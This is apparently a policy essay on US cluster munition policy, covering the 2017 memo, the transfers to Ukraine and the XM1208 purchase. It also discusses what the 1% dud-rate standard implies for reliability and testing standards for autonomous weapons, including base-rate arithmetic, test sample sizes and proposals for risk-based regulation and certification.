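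### Abandonment or stop-gap

Human Rights Watch called the new policy "a gigantic step backward". Mary Wareham, its arms advocacy director, said the United States had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on alternatives and then decided to keep the unsafe weapons. Feinstein called the decision "unbelievable", and Leahy accused the Pentagon of "perpetuating the use of an indiscriminate weapon".

Boone saw the change as "a stop-gap measure" that gave the services time to develop compliant weapons and avoided a "self-imposed capability gap". In CSBA's *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, he also argued that the old rule was "overly stringent" because it counted every bomblet that failed to explode as a dud, including those that had made themselves inert.

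Boone has a point about inert bomblets, but it is an argument for changing the test for new weapons and does not justify keeping the old bomblets, many of which have simple mechanical fuzes and no way of making themselves safe.

A stop-gap should also end, but President Joe Biden had not reviewed the policy by August 2022, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2022). In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) still described the 2017 memo as the most recent US policy. Boone's reading fits the rules on purchases reasonably well, but the critics have been closer to the truth about the use of old stock.

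### How the shells for Ukraine got past Congress

Shanahan could not change the 1% condition on exports because Congress had written it into law. The condition was an obstacle when Ukraine asked for cluster shells, since even the Pentagon's figure for their dud rate, 2.35%, was too high.

The Biden administration got around the export prohibition with Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president give military aid without regard to certain other laws after determining that doing so is "important to the security interests of the United States". Secretary of State Antony Blinken used it on 7 July 2023 for up to $122 million in aid. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department told Congress that the prohibition would otherwise have applied. Some descriptions of the law cite a stricter test, "vital" to security interests, which applies to sales and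 not to weapons given as aid.

So the administration used an exception that Congress had provided, and Congress chose not to remove it. Senior members of the foreign affairs and armed services committees in both houses had urged the transfer that March. On 13 July the House voted 276 to 147 against an amendment to prohibit cluster munition transfers to Ukraine.

The administration argued that Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells and that its suppliers could not make enough. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said cluster shells would fill the gap until production caught up, which might take "months". The government was still notifying Congress of new transfers on 2 December 2024, almost 17 months later. By then it had also sent cluster versions of a ballistic missile and announced a transfer of air-launched cluster weapons.

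The export law also requires a buyer to keep the weapons away from civilians. Ukraine accepted a similar restriction, promising in writing not to fire the shells into populated urban areas. It also promised to record where it used them and to clear the duds after the war. The administration set aside the 1% limit but cited the restrictions on use when it argued for the transfer.

The shells were available partly because of the 2017 decision. The Pentagon's Colin Kahl said the United States had "hundreds of thousands" of them. Under the Gates policy, they would have left the active inventory by the end of 2018. Many might still have been waiting for disposal in 2023, given the backlog, but the military would have stopped maintaining them for use. If the transfer helped Ukraine defend itself, that is a good argument for Shanahan's decision.

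In August 2026, Türkiye asked for American permission to make a larger transfer of old US-designed cluster munitions to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists 47,000 artillery shells, 2,524 rockets and 70 missiles. The American military had stopped using that type of shell in 1994. The shells and rockets hold about 10.1 million bomblets of types with dud rates of 14% to 23% in testing. Even at 14%, firing them all would leave about 1.4 million duds, compared with about 100,000 at 1%.

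The State Department told Congress it was prepared to authorize the transfer. Military Periscope's *Turkey Plans Heavy Artillery and Missile Transfer to Ukraine* (2026) expected the transfer to go ahead because Congress was in recess throughout the review period. Human Rights Watch said it was not publicly known whether the Trump administration had formally overridden the export condition, as the Biden administration had.

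### The XM1208 purchase

The Pentagon also resumed buying cluster munitions for its own use. On 30 September 2025 it awarded Tomer, a company owned by the Israeli government, a contract worth up to $829.1 million for XM1208 artillery shells. The contract and an initial purchase of $210 million became public in February 2026. Basmaci and Chappell, in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*, call the deal the largest recorded Pentagon weapons purchase from Israel. They also report that in December 2025 the Army began looking for American manufacturers able to make 30,000 of the shells a year.

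Each XM1208 releases nine submunitions that scatter tungsten fragments. In 2018 the Army began testing the M999, an Israeli anti-personnel shell that also carries nine submunitions with self-destruct features, and the XM1208 looks like its successor. Nine is below the treaty's limit of ten, but the treaty also requires each submunition to detect and engage a single target. A bomblet designed to spray fragments over an area does not do this.

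If the treaty does prohibit the XM1208, the shell has to qualify under Shanahan's memo by either its dud rate or its safety features. Human Rights Watch groups it with munitions that the United States says fail less than 1% of the time. If that is accurate, the XM1208 would leave at most about one dud for every 11 shells fired, while the old M483A1 leaves about two duds per shell even at the Pentagon's 2.35% rate.

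Members of Congress have asked for the test data needed to support the claim. On 20 March 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Chrissy Houlahan and three colleagues wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to request the XM1208's dud rate and "the testing conditions used to ascertain" it (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They also asked why the department had awarded the contract without competition, when it might use or transfer the shells, and what had happened to the policy on cluster munitions. They requested answers by 3 April.

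The dud rate matters less than the letter implies, because the Pentagon's own policy allows it to buy the shell at any dud rate if every submunition has the four safety features.

### The Iran war and the limits of condemnation

Three days before that letter, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran for firing cluster munitions at Israel, calling them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Shanahan's memo, which was still in force, described them as "legitimate weapons with clear military utility". Cooper was one of the combatant commanders whose approval the memo requires before American forces use the older types.

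Human Rights Watch suggested that the remark might reflect a change in military thinking, but one sentence about an enemy's attack is weak evidence of that. Basmaci and Chappell recall that Linda Thomas-Greenfield, Biden's ambassador to the United Nations, told Russia that cluster munitions "have no place on the battlefield". The Biden administration later sent cluster munitions to Ukraine.

Researchers have not confirmed that the United States used cluster munitions in its war with Iran in 2026. Nicolo Scarpat, a policy researcher, said there were allegations of use by Israel, the United States or both, but the annual *Cluster Munition Monitor* could not verify them (The National, *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026).

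The evidence that American aircraft dropped scatterable mines is stronger. In March, Iranian state media showed devices near Shiraz that independent experts identified as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines. CBS News reported that Central Command declined to comment. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) describes an Air Force photograph from 2 April of a fighter carrying the type of bomb that releases such mines. Whether this counts as cluster munition use depends on the definition. The bombs open in the air like other cluster munitions, but the Dublin treaty excludes mines. A dud rate would make little sense for mines anyway, since they are supposed to lie unexploded until something sets them off.

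The Pentagon under Hegseth also rolled back restrictions on American use of antipersonnel mines in December 2025, and the following month's National Defense Strategy no longer listed reducing civilian harm as an explicit consideration, as Human Rights Watch noted in *US* (2026).

### Lithuania leaves the treaty

Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the weapons. Its parliament voted to withdraw on 18 July 2024, and the withdrawal became final in March 2025. Its defense minister used reasoning similar to Shanahan's earlier argument, telling parliament that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which abilities it would not use.

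Countries can also leave a treaty, but doing so takes more than a memo. To withdraw, Lithuania needed a parliamentary vote, its president's signature and formal notice to the United Nations, and then had to wait six months. Vanuatu joined in September 2025, and a year later the treaty had 112 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). The organization knew of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party since the treaty's adoption in 2008. It identified five countries that used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026 (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine), none of which had ever joined.

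## How the case bears on reliability standards for autonomous weapons

Both sides of the autonomous-weapons debate cite cluster munitions as a precedent, but they mostly mean the Dublin treaty or the weapons' technology, not the Pentagon's 1% standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) does cite the Gates memo in an endnote, as evidence that the treaty changed policy even in countries that never joined. The timing makes that plausible, but Shanahan had replaced the memo almost five years before the paper appeared. Lessons from the 1% rule for autonomous weapons must therefore be inferred largely from how the rule fared.

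The Sensor Fuzed Weapon belongs to both debates. The Pentagon said it met the 1% standard, and it is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition because its sensors choose the target after release. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper updated in December 2025, lists sensor-fuzed munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use. The 1% standard covered only the duds the weapon left behind, not its choice of targets.

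### The American argument for improvement

In April 2018, four months after Shanahan dropped the 2018 deadline, the United States submitted *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* to the CCW. The paper argues for improving autonomous weapons instead of banning them, on the grounds that automation already protects civilians and could protect them better. Self-destruct devices reduce the danger from shots that miss. Software can help commanders notice civilians and predict what a strike will do, and accurate guidance lets them use fewer weapons with smaller warheads. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper ends by asking states to encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it.

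The bridge example is good evidence for guided bombs but much weaker evidence for weapons that choose their own targets, because people chose the bridge as the target.

The American delegation also cited the cluster munitions treaty in support of its case, although the United States has not joined it. The delegation said the treaty recognizes the value of electronic self-destruction, self-deactivation and submunitions that each engage a single target, and gave the Sensor Fuzed Weapon as an example of a submunition weapon that reduces the risk to civilians. It left out the treaty's other two conditions, which limit the number and weight of submunitions. The treaty bans the Sensor Fuzed Weapon because it carries ten submunitions, one more than the limit. The Dublin negotiators evidently did not think sensors and self-destruct devices were enough without a cap on numbers. The BONUS shell, which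 the US Army ordered that same month, would have been a better example because it has only two submunitions.

The paper does not mention the 1% standard. The American requirements it describes come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A weapon must complete its attacks in the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask a human operator. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), which the United States submitted to the CCW, says that a weapon may attack targets that nobody specifically chose if it performs with "sufficient reliability", for instance by consistently identifying incoming projectiles. It also calls for testing before a weapon enters service. None of these requirements includes a numerical threshold like 1%.

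### The treaty as a model for a ban

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) takes the cluster munitions treaty as one of several models for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch thinks such control depends partly on reliability, time to deliberate and limits on where a weapon can operate, but it considers none of these sufficient alone. Under the proposed ban, a weapon with an excellent test record would still be illegal if nobody could control what it attacked.

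Docherty also sees a lesson in how countries negotiated the treaty. In Just Security (2023), she described a CCW meeting that May where diplomats argued past midnight over a report on autonomous weapons. They agreed that countries must not use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance" with the law of war, which Docherty called true but rather obvious. By then 91 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the CCW's consensus rule blocked one. The United States, Britain, Australia and South Korea were among the countries that preferred voluntary measures, and Russia repeatedly obstructed even those. Docherty suggested moving the talks elsewhere, as Norway had done with cluster munitions, and starting with an agreed goal, a deadline and the option of a vote.

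In December 2025, the ICRC was still calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its president and the UN secretary-general had asked governments to finish negotiating one by 2026.

Docherty also argued that the treaty had created a stigma that restrained even countries outside it, but this argument has held up less well. She noted that NATO members had turned down Ukraine's request for cluster munitions, but the Biden administration approved the shells about six weeks later. The treaty's record among its members is much better, though the countries that joined may have been those that needed the weapons least.

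Another reason to prefer a ban, according to Scharre and Lamberth, is that countries find a simple rule easier to follow. "No cluster munitions" is clear and memorable, even though the treaty's definition lets some similar weapons through. "No more than 1% duds" is nearly as short, but other countries cannot tell from the outside whether an army is complying with it.

In *Autonomous weapons*, an essay for the campaign group Article 36, Richard Moyes points out that an army needn't claim its weapon can tell soldiers from civilians. It can instead claim that everyone in a particular building is an enemy fighter, and send in a weapon that attacks any human shape there for a short time. Moyes calls this bounded area and period a "partition". Moyes, who also co-wrote the 2009 study of the treaty's definition, sees a forerunner in sensor-fuzed weapons, where the commander chooses the search area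 and the sensors select a target. He argues that once governments accept small partitions, they will have no clear grounds for refusing larger ones.

This is a prediction, and a treaty could set fixed limits on area and time. But a government can drop a time limit, as the United States did with its 2018 deadline for old cluster munitions.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow the others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes.

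It cites the conditions in the cluster munitions treaty as one possible starting point for such rules. A cap on attacks would work much like the treaty's cap on submunitions, because both limit the damage even if the technology fails completely. The ICRC puts less weight on technical safeguards alone. It would require a self-destruct or similar device where a person cannot step in, but says that having one does not by itself satisfy a commander's legal duty to take precautions.

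### Counting wrongful attacks

A deminer who finds an unexploded bomblet knows that it failed, but an investigator who finds a burned-out truck may not know whether the strike was an error. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. The wreck may not show whether the vehicle was still in that use when it was hit.

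Attacks on people are even harder to classify. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection during the theft if it is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain. The ICRC argues that such judgments are hard to reduce to a "quantitative formula". Even an attack on a military target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

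Before testers could calculate an error rate, they would have to agree on the right answer in each case. That is fairly easy for some targets, such as a missile flying toward a ship or an enemy submarine, which remains a military target throughout a patrol. A reliability threshold would therefore work best for the kinds of targets that autonomous weapons mostly attack today, and worst for people and ordinary vehicles, where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

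A maximum failure rate could still add to existing law, since it would at least limit how often an army could accept equipment malfunctions. The United States maintains that unintended harm from such a malfunction does not in itself violate the law of war.

### What "99% reliable" could mean

Even when the right answers are clear, a single percentage can be badly misleading. Take an invented example, in which a weapon searches an area containing 10,000 objects. Of these, 100 are lawful targets and 9,900 are civilian. The weapon classifies each kind correctly 99% of the time and attacks whatever it takes for a target:

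100 × 0.99 = 99 lawful targets attacked

9,900 × 0.01 = 99 civilian objects attacked

If an autonomous weapon encounters 9,900 civilian objects and 100 targets, and half of its attacks hit civilian objects, its manufacturer could still truthfully call it 99% accurate. The same would be true of a weapon that never attacked anything, since it would be right about every civilian object and wrong only about the 100 targets. A useful standard would need separate limits for attacking civilian objects and for failing to attack targets.

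The result also depends on where the army uses the weapon. With the same sensors and software, the numbers change as follows:

| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Lawful targets attacked | Civilian objects attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilian objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

An army that releases 10,000 bomblets with a 1% dud rate can expect about 100 duds, whether or not any enemy soldiers are there. The number of mistakes an autonomous weapon makes, however, depends on how many civilian objects it examines, which grows with the area it searches and the time it spends searching. The American commentaries of 2020 allow for this by telling commanders to consider both how often a system mistakes civilian objects for military ones and how many military targets are in the area.

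Suppose a government wanted no more than one attack in a hundred to hit a civilian object, in the case with 100 lawful targets. The weapon could then make only one mistake among the 9,900 civilian objects, an error rate of about 0.01%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take almost 30,000 trials without a mistake, compared with 299 for a 1% standard:

0.9999²⁹⁹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.05

Testing software can be much cheaper than firing shells, because testers can replay recorded images. But 30,000 images of similar cars on the same few roads are not 30,000 independent trials. If the software mistakes one truck with a ladder on its roof for a rocket launcher, it will probably make the same mistake with the next such truck.

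### The weapon, its user and its surroundings

Nathan Wood, who writes on the ethics of military technology, argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that no weapon has a single reliability figure. Even a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest, and a trained marine who keeps sand out of the mechanism will have fewer problems than a novice. Wood therefore thinks we should ask how reliable a weapon is for a particular task and a particular user.

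Wood's most telling example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area. Most such missiles cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a commander fires one where both are present, it may hit the civilian transmitter even though it works as designed. A test that counted only malfunctions would miss this error, which Wood blames on the commander rather than the missile.

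Wood uses this argument against critics who say autonomous weapons are too unreliable to allow. It applies equally to anyone who would permit them based on one test result. Gates's standard did cover different environments, which required far more testing.

Surroundings matter more for systems that use machine learning. In April 2026, the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that engineers had first trained Maven, a Pentagon system that identifies objects in images, on imagery from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven was of little use for tracking refugees there until the engineers added images of Ukraine. The M85 bomblet had a similar problem when it went from tests on Norwegian gravel to use in Lebanese fields. ARI adds that a machine-learning system can be confidently wrong in a new setting without giving its operator any warning.

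Enemies will also deliberately try to make autonomous weapons err, whereas olive trees that keep a cluster munition's fuze from working were not planted for that purpose. Researchers have made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by putting a few pieces of tape on the sign. An army facing an autonomous weapon would have a strong reason to look for similar tricks, including ones that no tester had thought of. The measured error rate could then rise sharply after the first few weeks of a war.

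Wood's point about users applies to the Patriot, an American air-defense system that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. As ARI recounts, the Army responded to the first incident by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before they could fire. An officer later ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, but the system was in automatic mode, so the order triggered an attack that brought down a second friendly aircraft. Testing the missile or radar alone would not have revealed that danger.

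### Risk thresholds and certification

Some proposals keep a threshold but don't base it on a single failure rate. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, adapts a method that climate scientists use to assess risk. Under this approach, risk depends on what could go wrong with a weapon, who and what is within its reach, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. A drone carrying cluster munitions would score as more hazardous than one with a smaller blast, even if both recognized targets equally well. Governments and other interested groups would agree on how much risk to tolerate, and on that basis prohibit a weapon, permit it with conditions or permit it broadly.

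This approach accounts for much of what the 1% figure left out, including the number of people exposed. But it loses the figure's main attraction, that anyone with the test data could check it. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which global community should decide how much risk is acceptable. The Pentagon avoided that difficulty with cluster munitions by deciding alone, both when it set the standard and when it changed its policy in 2017.

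The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law* reports that Charles Trumbull, a State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, considered a universal testing standard impractical because countries disclose so little about how they review weapons and would find it hard to coordinate. He recommended non-binding good practices for testing, quality control, failsafes and training. Countries could agree on these more easily than on a 1% rule, though they would also find them easier to ignore.

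ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data and known gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated it, its known failures, and the uses for which it was unsuitable. This requirement would improve on the Gates policy because it would apply before the military had stockpiled a weapon and come to depend on it, and because a later defense secretary could not cancel the requirement with a memo. But its effect would still depend on how strictly officials applied it, as the waiver for the M30 rocket under Cohen's policy showed.

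ARI also proposes its own numerical rule, that a person have at least five seconds to consider each lethal attack. This is far easier to verify than an error rate, but five seconds may not be enough. ARI calls it a bare minimum and says that operators with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot incidents, cannot properly assess and override a recommendation. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would exempt defensive systems that have to react quickly, which might well include the Patriot.

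### What testing can do, and what a ban has to define

Tests are much better at exposing a bad weapon than at proving a good one. A system that wrongly attacked one civilian object in ten would almost certainly make at least one mistake in 299 trials. Testing exposed some bad cluster munitions, including the rocket warhead that the US Army stopped buying in 2008. Supporters of a ban on some autonomous weapons also want testing. The ICRC calls reliability and accuracy critical to whether a weapon is lawful, but it objects to treating a legal review, however thorough, as a substitute for international limits.

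A ban also raises measurement problems. Blanchard and colleagues note that weapons range from very predictable to very unpredictable, so a ban on "unpredictable" ones requires someone to decide how unpredictable is too unpredictable. "Meaningful" human control needs a similar decision. A ban on weapons that target people seems more precise, but it would be harder to verify than the Dublin conditions. An army might change a drone's software so that it targets people instead of tanks, and the drone would look the same to an inspector.

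Designers can build some limits into the hardware. A drone with a single warhead can make only one attack, whatever its software does. But this doesn't limit the number of drones, and an army can launch thousands. The Dublin treaty has the same gap, since it limits the number of submunitions in each shell but not the number of shells.
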